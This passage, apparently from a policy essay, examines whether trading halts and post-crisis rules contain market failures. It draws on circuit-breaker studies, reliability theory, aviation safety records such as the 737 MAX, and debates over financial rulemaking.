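The exchanges produced the fullest account of the four halts of March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) measured how far the midpoint between each share's best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. It compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other days between 24 February and 1 May, which were also turbulent.

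On the halt days these movements were unusually large before trading stopped. Soon after trading resumed, they fell to about the level of the other turbulent days, and for exchange-traded funds nearly to January's level. Every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days when the halt came just after the opening, the opening and reopening auctions together attracted about as much trading as January's opening auctions, so the halts do not seem to have driven traders away. In the first half hour after trading resumed, more shares hit their upper price bands than their lower ones, so many prices were rising sharply.

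The group took the calmer prices as a possible sign that the halts had worked. But share prices usually move most in the first minutes of the day, and three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, so some calming would have followed anyway. The exchanges were also judging their own rule, with advisers from large trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu.

*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' industry body, the World Federation of Exchanges, analysed high-frequency records of trades and quotes. It found that after the halts, returns stabilised, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. Selling pressure also fell more than it did after halts in single shares. The findings agree with the working group's verdict, but both come from the exchanges' side.

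*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is less reassuring about the first minutes after a halt. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought shares that had fallen a long way. The results can be reconciled if markets are volatile for a few minutes after reopening and calmer after that. The paper uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group. This is difficult here because a market-wide halt stops every American share at once, leaving no unaffected group trading on the same day.

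Chen doubted that the halts were needed. He told Vereckey that the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the threshold. The MWCB Working Group's figures partly support him. In the minutes before the halt of 18 March, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was about the same as in January for most kinds of securities. On the other three days fewer shares were on offer, but many stocks had not yet opened. The halts of 27 October 1997 and 18 March 2020 both came after hours of trading, when buyers were still present. Neither shows whether a halt can bring back buyers who have left, the situation Greenwald and Stein had in mind.

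### Tests of the magnet effect

A test of the magnet effect has to separate a rush to beat the halt from ordinary heavy selling on a bad day. Goldstein and Kavajecz had an unusual chance to try this because the Dow approached the 1997 trigger twice. It came within six points just before 2 p.m. and recovered, then reached the trigger at 2:36. They compared the half hour before each of these moments with an earlier half hour, when the index was falling but still far from the trigger.

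In the last nine minutes before both near approaches to the trigger, the average size of cancelled buy orders rose significantly, but not in the earlier half hour. This fits the magnet effect. The evidence from sellers was weaker, because large orders to sell at any price were common both near the trigger and in the earlier half hour. If there was a magnet effect, it came more from buyers withdrawing than from sellers rushing to sell. Goldstein and Kavajecz thought that part of what they saw was the result of a busy, falling market.

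The 2024 study by Chen and his co-authors examined days on which the market moved closer to a halt, whether or not it reached one. Using records of individual trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, they calculated the distance to the nearest threshold at each moment. Vereckey reports that as the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises. These results matched the model.

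This approach yields far more observations than studying the halts themselves. But the market gets closer to the threshold only by falling, and a falling market tends to be more volatile whether or not a halt is near. The pattern therefore fits the model but does not show that the threshold caused it. A similar fall with no threshold nearby would provide better evidence, but every large American fall since 2013 has had one.

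Studies of other markets and other kinds of halt disagree.

- Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found none. Trading became slower and less aggressive as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices even turned back.
- In the Chinese index futures market, Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found that neither volatility nor the chance of a fall changed when a market-wide halt was close. But the chance of a sudden price jump rose significantly.
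- For the four American halts of 2020, *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the market stopped.

Clapham's result held whether the exchange published its thresholds or kept them secret. Traders can't rush to beat a threshold they don't know, so a magnet effect should have made trading differ between the two cases.

The American result for 2020 is weaker than it looks, because March 2020 offers little more than a single case for testing whether traders rush to trade before a halt. The index drifted down to the threshold over a couple of hours of normal trading only on 18 March. The halt of 16 March came too soon after the opening for anyone to study the approach, and on 9 and 12 March most of the fall had already happened overnight. The MWCB Working Group recorded the range of pre-opening prices for SPY, a fund that follows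 the S&P 500. It was about 8.6% on 9 March, 7.9% on 12 March and 10% on 16 March, compared with an average of 0.7% in January.

The length of the halt may explain part of the disagreement. In the model by Chen and his co-authors, investors sell because they will be unable to trade for the rest of the day. A 15-minute pause gives them much less reason to sell. Officials suspected a rush to sell in the last minutes of 27 October 1997 and before the Chinese closures of 2016, and in both cases the market was approaching a threshold that would end trading until the next day. If the length of the halt does matter, the current American rule should be safest at 7% and more dangerous near 20%, where trading would stop for the day, but no fall has come near 20% since the rule began.

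### When a halt in one market moves selling to another

Shares, futures and funds depend on one another for their prices, so a halt in one market can disturb the rest. In Subrahmanyam's model, one rule halts both a large, busy market and a smaller one linked to it. As the threshold approaches, traders move from the large market to the small one. The large market becomes less volatile but harder to trade in, while the small one becomes busier and more volatile. A regulator who watched only the large market might conclude that the rule had calmed prices.

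Halts that cover only some markets can cause more obvious trouble. On 6 May 2010, a five-second pause helped the futures market but didn't cover individual shares, which collapsed. On 24 August 2015, funds could not be priced properly because many of the shares they held had not opened for trading.

Something similar may have happened on the nights before the halts of March 2020. At the time, futures exchanges did not let S&P 500 futures fall more than 5% overnight, and on 9, 12 and 16 March the futures reached that limit before the share markets opened. SPY had no such limit, and its ranges show that it moved much further. On the four halt days, five to nine times as many SPY shares traded before the opening as in January. Some of that trading probably came from people who could not sell futures below the limit, although frightened investors would have sold the fund anyway.

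The futures exchange CME not only widened the overnight limit to 7% but also, since October 2020, reopens its index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, five minutes before shares. Traders can therefore see a price for the market as a whole before the auctions for single shares begin. This is a different way to address the problem of 24 August 2015, because it gives traders at least one price they can rely on.

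China's market-wide halts were complicated by the daily price limits on each share. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their upper limit while the rest of the market was collapsing. The pull of a share's own limit grew stronger as a market-wide halt became more likely. On one measure, it was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the threshold for a halt. The figure is uncertain because the sample was so small, but it suggests that market-wide halts and price limits can strengthen each other's side effects. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both days on which the rule closed the market. They found that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news, and they examined how the effects spread between the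 two classes of Chinese shares, A-shares and B-shares.

### Why the data cannot show that halts kept failures small

Researchers can't observe how a day with a trading halt would have gone without it, so they usually compare the market just before the halt with the market some time later. This comparison is biased towards finding that halts calm markets, because a halt begins at one of the most violent moments of a bad day, and most such moments pass. On 6 May 2010, prices recovered within minutes without a market-wide halt. If one had stopped trading near the low, it would have appeared to cause the recovery.

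Five days of American halts are a small sample. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, collected nine halts in six countries. But all nine took place in March 2020, so they share one cause and one set of government responses.

Another approach is to compare countries with and without halts during the same crash. The Tel Aviv market already had halts in October 1987, and *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) found that they reduced the first losses and the surplus of sell orders at the next day's opening but made no difference in the longer run. *Critical Market Crashes* observes that France, Switzerland and Israel, which had strict halts in 1987, also had some of the largest total losses. Together, these findings suggest that halts spread a fall over time without making it smaller. But countries differ in many other ways,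 and those with unstable markets may be more likely to adopt strict halts.

Halts in single shares are much more frequent, but they don't clearly work better. Goldstein and Kavajecz cite a 1994 study by Lee, Ready and Seguin, which concluded that such halts increased both trading volume and volatility, and work by Corwin and Lipson, which found that investors were reluctant to leave orders in the book around a halt. Exchange officials decided on those halts case by case, so the findings may not apply to automatic pauses under limit up-limit down. Officials also tended to halt shares that already had some unusual problem, and those shares might have been volatile anyway.

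The studies record price movements, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the number of waiting orders, over periods from a few seconds to a few days. But whether a failure stays contained depends more on whether brokers and clearinghouses can still pay what they owe, and the Brady report had this in mind when it proposed halts. A halt could worsen trading conditions for an hour and still prevent a default, or it could calm prices while a large firm failed.

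The models and the data also deal mainly with investors who react to news, and only a few studies consider what a halt does to a faulty program. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a burst of mistaken orders that hits the market for a fixed time. In the simulation, a price limit moves any order outside the band to its edge, whereas a halt blocks all new orders and cancellations. The period of mistaken orders continues during the halt, so a long enough halt can protect the market by outlasting the error. Real faults may not end by themselves. Knight's router kept sending orders for 45 minutes, until staff stopped it, so a 15-minute halt would have helped only if staff had used the time to find and disconnect it.

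## Reliability theory and the aviation record on fixing one failure at a time

Trading data cannot settle whether the rules kept failures small. Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how often systems fail, addresses the simpler question of how much a system improves if people remove each cause of failure the first time they see it. The answer supports the optimists if several conditions hold, and commercial aviation comes much closer to meeting them than financial markets do.

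### A ceiling on the failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) gives a worst-case estimate of how reliable software will be after long use. The British nuclear industry paid for the work, and Bloomfield later co-wrote the paper that compared markets with nuclear plants.

Suppose a system has N failure modes. Mode i strikes at random, on average r_i times a year, and engineers remove it completely as soon as it has struck once. The chance that it has not yet struck after t years is exp(−r_i·t), which means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −r_i·t. Only modes that have not struck yet can still cause a failure, so the expected number of failures a year is:

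Failure rate after t years = sum over all modes of r_i·exp(−r_i·t)

Nobody knows the individual rates, but each term has a maximum. The table shows what three different modes would add after ten years.

| How often the mode strikes | Chance that it has not struck in 10 years | Failures a year it still adds |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.005% | 0.00005 |
| Once in 10 years | 37% | 0.037 |
| Once in 100 years | 90% | 0.009 |

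A frequent failure mode has almost certainly occurred already, so engineers have removed it. A very rare one is probably still there but seldom causes a failure. A mode contributes most when its rate is between these extremes, at r_i = 1/t, where its term equals 1/(e·t). The total for N modes therefore cannot exceed N/(e·t). This limit halves each time the period of use doubles, whatever the individual rates are.

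In an invented example, a market has 10 failure modes and has spent 38 years fixing them, roughly the time since the first market-wide halt rule of 1988. The ceiling is 10 ÷ (2.718 × 38), or about 0.1 failures a year. If a new technology then brings five new modes, the ceiling for those five after one year is 5 ÷ 2.718, or about 1.8 failures a year, nearly twenty times as high as for the ten old ones. The 38 years of experience don't lower it, because the new modes have had only one year in which to appear. The actual rate could be much lower. If each new mode caused a failure only once a century, the five would add 0.05 failures a year.

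Bishop and Bloomfield compared their ceiling on the failure rate with records of real programs. In one experiment, three versions of a program contained 31 different faults, and the software mostly ran longer between failures than the theory's minimum. A fault introduced by a correction caused the only failure that came far too early. Some telephone exchange equipment sometimes ran more than ten times as long as the minimum, but it became less reliable again when companies installed it at new sites, where different settings or patterns of use may have activated new faults.

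### Where the conditions fail

The calculation assumes that each cause is removed after one failure. Bishop and Bloomfield also considered faults that are hard to diagnose and are corrected only after several failures. If each fault takes three failures to correct, the ceiling triples to about 0.3 failures a year for the ten old modes. The ceiling does not apply to causes that are never removed, because they keep their original failure rate however long the system runs. For example, NASA tried repeatedly to stop the space shuttle from shedding the kind of foam that destroyed Columbia, but had not succeeded, according to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

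Fixes can also introduce faults, as the pauses and delayed openings of 24 August 2015 did. Bishop and Bloomfield were not very worried about this, because the same ceiling applies to a new fault from the day of the correction, so in the long run it adds no more than the fault it replaced. But this argument holds only if most fixes add no new faults. If every two fixes create one new fault, a system that starts with 10 faults will need 20 fixes before it has none left. If every fix creates one, the system will always have faults.

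The set of failure modes and the way people use the system must also stay the same. Bishop and Bloomfield showed that if use changes in a regular cycle, the failure rate jumps at each change but returns to the ceiling once the software has been through every kind of use. Markets do not follow such a cycle, because traders keep adopting new methods. If new technology brings one new failure mode every two years, and each causes one failure before someone fixes it, the market will in the long run have about one failure every two years. Faster or better fixes cannot lower that rate, but introducing fewer new modes or finding them before they cause failures can. These conditions are especially hard to meet with AI agents, because developers release new models several times a year.

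Someone also has to notice each failure and find its cause. In markets this can take years, as the late discovery of Navinder Sarao's spoofing showed. The formula also requires an estimate of N, and *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes that the ceiling is invalid once people have found more faults than the estimate allowed for. Software engineers can roughly estimate N from the length of the program, but there is no comparable method for a market.

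Even when every condition holds, the ceiling limits how often a system fails, not how much damage each failure does. Years of fixing remove the frequent failure modes and leave mostly rare ones, which may be the worst. Ten failures a year that cost $1 million each do less harm than one failure every ten years that costs $1 billion, so losses can grow even as the failure rate falls.

### Systems tuned to past shocks

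A stronger criticism is that protecting a system against known shocks can make it more vulnerable to others. Carlson, a physicist, and Doyle, an engineer, proposed this idea in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, using a model of a forest. A spark that hits a tree burns it and every tree connected to it. The forester can leave strips empty as firebreaks, but each strip takes up ground where trees could grow. The forester knows where sparks usually land, so he puts most of the firebreaks there and leaves large unbroken patches elsewhere.

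For example, suppose a 72-hectare forest has equal northern and southern halves and enough firebreaks for 12 patches. If nine in ten fires start in the north, a forester who wants to minimize the average loss makes nine small patches there and three large ones in the south.

| | Tuned to past fires | Divided evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in the north | 9 of 4 hectares | 6 of 6 hectares |
| Patches in the south | 3 of 12 hectares | 6 of 6 hectares |
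| Average loss if 90% of fires start in the north | 4.8 hectares | 6 hectares |
| Average loss if 90% of fires start in the south | 11.2 hectares | 6 hectares |
| Largest possible fire | 12 hectares | 6 hectares |

The tuned forest does better as long as fires start where they used to, and much worse if they move. Carlson and Doyle found the same in their simulations. On a 32-by-32 grid, the tuned forest kept trees on more than 90% of the ground on average, even after a fire. But when sparks fell evenly on a forest tuned to an uneven pattern, larger fires were more likely than smaller ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak was enough to let a fire through. They suggested that a designer might learn where sparks fall from the history of past fires, as regulators do when they write rules after each failure.

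The model is very simple, and Carlson and Doyle wrote that it was "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". It also makes large fires too rare relative to small ones. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved the model exactly and found that raising the size threshold tenfold should make fires above it about 32 times as rare. In records of actual forest fires, they are only about three times as rare.

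Their main reply, though, was that the forest is fragile because the forester aims for the largest possible average harvest. When they made the forester also dislike very large losses, the largest patches shrank, and fires that destroyed the whole forest disappeared. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average harvest fell only from 90.4% of the forest to 90.0%, or to 88.8% with a very strong dislike of large losses. They expected this forest to cope better when sparks fell in new places, but did not test it. The even forest in the table has the same advantage. It loses 1.2 hectares per fire in normal times, and no fire can burn more than six hectares, wherever it starts.

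Having many decision-makers may also help. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) studied a version of the model in which many owners each manage part of the forest. As the number of owners grew, firebreaks followed the pattern of sparks less closely. At some intermediate numbers of owners, the forest withstood the usual fires and was not very fragile when the pattern changed. Stock markets also have many decision-makers, but a rule such as LULD makes them all use the same protection, so any gap in it affects the whole market.

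### Accidents without a single faulty part

Fixing one cause at a time is harder still if a failure has no single cause, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his view, serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow called such accidents normal because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

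His argument undermines the assumption that N is small. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of these may interact badly even if each part works. In the flash crash, the harm came from the combined effect of many firms' programs stopping trading, so reviewing each program separately would have found nothing wrong.

Perrow also thought that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. In 1966 the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan partly melted because a piece of zirconium that its builders had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant.

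One group of researchers replied that well-run organisations can overcome these dangers. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), summed up their view as the belief that organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". The researchers studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, which run risky operations with few disasters. They credited this partly to thorough learning from accidents and near misses, which post-incident rules also rely on.

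Dulac and colleagues found the reply unconvincing. They argued that air traffic control is safe because its designers kept its parts separate. Controllers handle different sectors, and large distances between aircraft leave time to correct mistakes. In their view, such examples support Perrow's theory. They also objected that landing on an aircraft carrier has a relatively high accident rate, and that the researchers had studied carriers in peacetime, when a captain can postpone flights.

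But Dulac and colleagues also rejected Perrow's conclusion that societies should not build the most dangerous systems of this kind. They argued that he considered only one way to improve safety, adding backup parts, which does make systems more complex. Engineers can instead simplify a system, loosen the links between its parts or limit the consequences of an accident. For example, a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every reason it might sink.

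This is the best answer to Perrow, but markets can only partly use it. The links between shares, funds and futures keep their prices consistent, so a regulator could not cut those links permanently without making the market worse at its main function. A trading pause loosens them for a few minutes, and only while something seems to be wrong.

### Aviation as the best case for fixing causes

Commercial aviation has fixed one cause of accidents after another for more than sixty years, and fatal accidents have become much rarer. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the rate of fatal jet accidents was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous ten years, while the number of flights rose by 22%. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts propeller aircraft and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared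 with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

Some of the improvement matches particular fixes. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) calculates that the rate of fatal accidents in which pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground, not knowing where they were, fell by 87% between the second generation of jets and the third, which had navigation displays and warnings of nearby terrain. Fatal accidents in which pilots lost control fell by 91% between the third generation and the fourth, whose software stops pilots from taking the aircraft beyond safe limits. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, because its own aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. Training and regulation also improved over the same period. Still, such large reductions in the accidents that the new equipment was meant to prevent are strong evidence that fixing causes can work.

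Aviation comes close to meeting the conditions of Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation. Jets made 33.1 million flights in 2025 by Boeing's count, so a fault that caused an accident once in a million flights would cause about 33 accidents a year. In contrast, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on only five days in its first 32 years. Aviation failures are also investigated openly. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it, and IATA now collects the safety recommendations from final reports for everyone to use.

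Even so, aviation does not meet some of the conditions. IATA found that countries had completed reports, as the convention requires, on only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure ranged from 81% in Russia and its neighbours to 19% in Africa. If a country does not publish a report, a known cause may remain unfixed elsewhere.

The 2025 figures also show why the frequency and size of accidents need separate attention. IATA's overall accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, while deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Two accidents caused more than three-quarters of the deaths. The worst, the crash of Air India flight 171, killed 241 people on board. Boeing and Airbus leave it out of their statistics for now because investigators have not established its cause, so Boeing lists only 67 deaths on board in 2025.

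One aircraft's crash does not usually bring down others, and the number of people on board and nearby limits the deaths. Fixing causes therefore only has to make accidents rarer. In a market, a failure in one place can spread to the rest, so making failures rarer is not enough.

Aviation also has measures to limit damage. In January 2025 fire destroyed a parked Airbus in South Korea, but all 176 people on board got out. The next month a jet overturned while landing in Toronto and slid upside down along the runway, and all 80 people on board survived. Airports are supposed to keep the ground beside runways clear and to use structures there that break easily, which reduces the harm whatever the reason an aircraft leaves the runway. IATA thinks that rigid obstacles near runways probably turned several survivable accidents in 2025 into fatal ones.

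### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in 2017, was a new version of an aircraft in service since the 1960s. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Each time it activated, MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

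On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for this situation. On 10 March 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days. The FAA let it fly again after 20 months, once Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act.

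MCAS was itself a fix for one problem, and it introduced a failure mode that earlier 737s did not have, so their decades of service offered almost no evidence about it. The first crash revealed this failure mode, and people responded within days, as the theory assumes, but a full response came only after a second crash. Boeing's summary lists no further loss of a 737 MAX from then to the end of 2025.

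Industry statistics can hide an episode like this. Airbus counts the 737 MAX in the third generation of jets, which dates from 1980, so its two crashes are averaged with the records of thousands of older aircraft. Airbus also plots a ten-year average for each generation, starting in the tenth year of service. The early years, when the theory allows the most failures from new modes, therefore appear only in averages with later, probably safer years.

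Grounding the fleet was a damage limit, because it would have worked whatever had caused the crashes, and regulators imposed it before investigators had finished. But people had to decide to act, and they did so only after the second crash. A price band takes effect without anyone deciding that the danger is serious enough.

New automation can also make flying safer. The software that stops pilots from exceeding an aircraft's limits was just as new in 1988, and it helped make loss of control much rarer. It was hard to predict that one system would help and the other would do harm, which is why protection is needed that does not depend on such predictions.

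### When a damage limit is worth more

Suppose the five new failure modes in the earlier example cause about 1.8 failures a year, the ceiling after one year, and each failure costs $400 million, somewhat less than Knight Capital lost. The expected loss is about $740 million a year. If a regulator guessed one of the five causes in advance and banned it, the expected loss would fall to about $590 million. Limiting every failure to $20 million would cut it to about $37 million, or to about $390 million if the limit worked only half the time. These figures are invented, but in both cases the limit reduces the loss more than the ban for any mix of causes in which no single one accounts for most of the loss.

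For the ten old modes, at 0.1 failures a year, the expected loss is only about $40 million a year, so a damage limit can save less than that. If the limit also stops normal business several times a year, it may cost more than it saves. The New York Stock Exchange's collar on program trading in the 1990s shows how such costs can build up. In an old, stable system, it makes more sense to fix the few causes that keep recurring.

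Damage limits therefore help most where new kinds of failure appear quickly and where one failure can spread to the rest of the system. Trading by AI agents seems likely to have both features, though so far the evidence on how such agents fail comes mainly from simulations. Cause-specific rules help most where the same failure happens often enough for investigators to understand it and where each failure stays separate from the others, as in aviation. They are also the main remedy for failures whose damage cannot be measured against a limit, such as unnoticed corruption of records.

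## Studies of rulemaking after crises

Reliability theory assumes that someone finds the cause of each failure and removes it. In finance, that job belongs to legislators, regulators and exchange committees, who often act under public pressure before anyone knows what went wrong. Scholars of law and politics disagree about whether a crisis is the worst time to write a rule or the only time it is possible to write one. Most of their cases come from banking and company law, so the record of trading rules is a fairly independent test of their claims.

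### Laws written in haste

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is the best-known critic of crisis laws. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she argues that legislators who want re-election have to be seen to act before anyone understands what caused a crisis. They have no time to design a remedy, so they adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared for other problems. Firms then adapt to the new law in ways nobody predicted. A law that turns out badly usually stays, because both houses of Congress and the president must agree to repeal it. Romano calls this pattern the "Iron Law" of US financial regulation.

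One of Romano's cases is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at large companies. It required independent audit committees, restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies certify their internal controls. She found little research to suggest that these measures would work, and they apparently did not help financial firms survive the crisis of 2007–09. Another of her cases is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required 400 new rules and 87 studies. A year later, regulators had missed 104 deadlines.

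Corrections to these rules came slowly. Congress separated commercial from investment banking in 1933 and did not reverse the separation until 1999, long after most experts considered it a mistake. Exempting the smallest companies from one expensive audit requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley took eight years.

Romano also discusses rules that were not rushed. The Basel accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must hold against losses, and central bankers and bank supervisors negotiated them over years with little press attention. The accords treated home mortgages and government bonds as relatively safe, which encouraged banks in many countries to buy them with borrowed money. Because these banks followed the same rules, they were all exposed at once when mortgage-related assets collapsed. Romano concludes that expertise and time are not enough to produce sound rules, because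 firms' reactions to a rule change the risks it was meant to control.

Romano's evidence for a general pattern is weaker than her evidence from individual cases. Romano (2024) reported that financial legislation follows crises and that crisis laws differ in their effects from laws passed in calmer times. Her discussant, Trebbi (2024), objected that she had counted only three banking crises between 1915 and 2016, although a broader definition gives 12 financial crises. He also doubted that the text of a law can show how strict it is. The same objection applies to Romano's comparison of Dodd-Frank, at 848 pages, with the 37-page banking act of 1933, since a long law may consist largely of exemptions.

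### Reform before the anger fades

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that reform follows crashes but thinks that waiting for calm would mean no reform. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he argues that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry lobbies all the time, and that only a crash makes enough voters angry to overcome that advantage. Once the anger fades, the industry wins exemptions and delays, so he thinks the usual problem with crisis laws is that they become too weak.

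Coffee (2018) gave more evidence of the cycle. He wrote that almost all changes to US financial rules since the JOBS Act of 2012, which made it easier for companies to raise money, had loosened them. Congress had even cut back the stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe downturn and which he thought might be the most useful part of Dodd-Frank. He saw no similar retreat in Europe, so the cycle may be partly due to American politics.

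The two also disagree about the remedy. Romano wants crisis laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them, because by then people should know what caused the crisis and what the law has done. She would also let regulators grant exemptions and try out alternatives on a small scale. Coffee replied that the industry would dominate any such review. He also pointed out that she had criticised Congress for acting without evidence and then proposed an untested remedy. Romano answered that 35 US states had adopted expiry laws for their agencies in the late 1970s. Reviews under those laws improved some agencies and closed some minor ones. She conceded that studies of the reviews were few and mostly qualitative.

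### How long the market rules took

The table lists the dates of the main rules that followed three market failures. It includes the consolidated audit trail, a shared record of orders in US shares and options that the SEC required after the flash crash.

| | Market-wide halts | LULD | Consolidated audit trail | Regulation SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 1987 crash, 19 October 1987 | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 |
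| First stopgap | Collar on index arbitrage, proposed February 1988 | Single-share pause, June 2010 | None | None |
| Adoption | October 1988 | May 2012, as a trial | July 2012 | November 2014 |
| Taking effect | October 1988 | April 2013 to February 2014 | In stages, complete by July 2024 | February 2015, with most duties from November 2015 |
| Permanent | March 2022, for the present version | April 2019 | Never a trial, but the SEC proposed replacing the rule in November 2026 | From adoption |

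Knight was only one of several failures behind Regulation SCI.

The SEC rushed only the stopgap rules. It introduced the single-share pause about five weeks after the flash crash, but then took two years to approve LULD, and the exchanges needed almost another year to start it. Knight's software failed two months after the approval and eight months before the first price bands took effect. The delay did harm in this case, because the bands would have slowed the price moves that Knight's orders caused.

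Regulators drew on existing proposals for both the market access rule and Regulation SCI, as Romano says, but both rules suited the problems they addressed. Congress's auditors had called for compulsory standards on exchanges' systems nine years before the SEC proposed them. This supports Coffee's view, because the SEC acted on a sensible measure only after a run of embarrassing failures made it urgent.

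Rules that Congress had not written into law also lingered. The New York Stock Exchange kept its collar on program trading for about 19 years, and the exchanges left the first point triggers unchanged for more than eight. Since 2012, however, the SEC has approved both LULD and the newer market-wide halts as trials that would expire unless renewed, much as Romano recommends.

The exchanges amended LULD repeatedly during its trial and fixed several faults that had appeared in August 2015, but they extended the market-wide rule for a decade without changing its thresholds. Coffee was right that the industry would run the reviews. The working groups consisted largely of exchanges and trading firms, but they recommended keeping the halts, which cost these firms little and also protect them. Coffee's theory better fits rules that impose heavy costs on a well-organised group, as Regulation AT and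 the audit trail did.

### Rules built like the systems they govern

Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, and Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, make a different criticism. In *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (2013), they argue that cheaper and faster computers have cut the cost of trading but made its accidents worse. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the financial system* quotes their addition to Murphy's Law, that with computers, whatever can go wrong "will go wrong faster and bigger".

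They propose that regulators write rules the way engineers design systems. Regulators would treat a market as a single system of software, machines and people, and put safeguards at several levels, because nobody can step in at the speed of modern trading. Regulators would also be able to check firms' systems automatically and continuously, and their rules would not depend on any particular technology.

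LULD comes closest to this ideal, since computers apply its formula to every order. By contrast, nobody had tested Knight's certificate of compliance against the software. But rules built as software can also have software faults, as the false trading pauses of June 2024 showed.

The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT came close to what Kirilenko and Lo wanted. The agency began asking for views on automated trading in 2013 and proposed the rule in November 2015. Trading firms, the clearing firms that guarantee their trades, and the exchanges would each have had to run automatic checks, so one could still stop an order that another had missed. Some fast-trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. They would also have had to keep their source code and show it to the agency on request, without a subpoena.

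Firms regard trading code as their most valuable secret, and the source-code requirement drew the fiercest opposition. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a version that would have made the code harder for it to obtain, but in June 2020 it withdrew the whole proposal. That December it adopted three principles instead. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through automatic checks, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

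Both theories can explain this outcome. The CFTC chairman objected that the rule would have frozen old controls in place, which is also Romano's worry. Coffee would point out that the CFTC withdrew the rule ten years after the flash crash, when few voters were still following the issue but the firms that would have paid for the rule were. The principles have one advantage over the market access rule, which is that an exchange's checks, such as price bands, apply to every order. But the exchange decides how strict those checks are, and it earns money from the trading they would block. The withdrawn rule would have kept a second and third layer of checks.

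### The consolidated audit trail

Regulators had no single record of the 2010 flash crash, so they had to piece together files from many exchanges and brokers, often in different formats. The SEC's standard system for requesting data from brokers, known as electronic blue sheets, listed only completed trades, so it did not show orders that traders had placed and then cancelled, which are the main evidence of spoofing. Almost 15 years later, SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw wrote in *Declawing The CAT* that the agency still did not know who had been harmed.

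Uyeda (2023), another commissioner, noted that the SEC proposed the audit trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. The agency adopted the rule in July 2012 and left the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, to design and run the system together. They had to agree on a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. They reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

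Brokers and exchanges report every step in the life of an order to the audit trail, which links the steps. If a customer asks to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another, then cancels 300 of those shares, an investigator can follow the whole sequence. The investigator can also see the same customer's orders at other brokers. The audit trail should make the next diagnosis faster and more reliable, but it does not block causes of failure or limit the damage.

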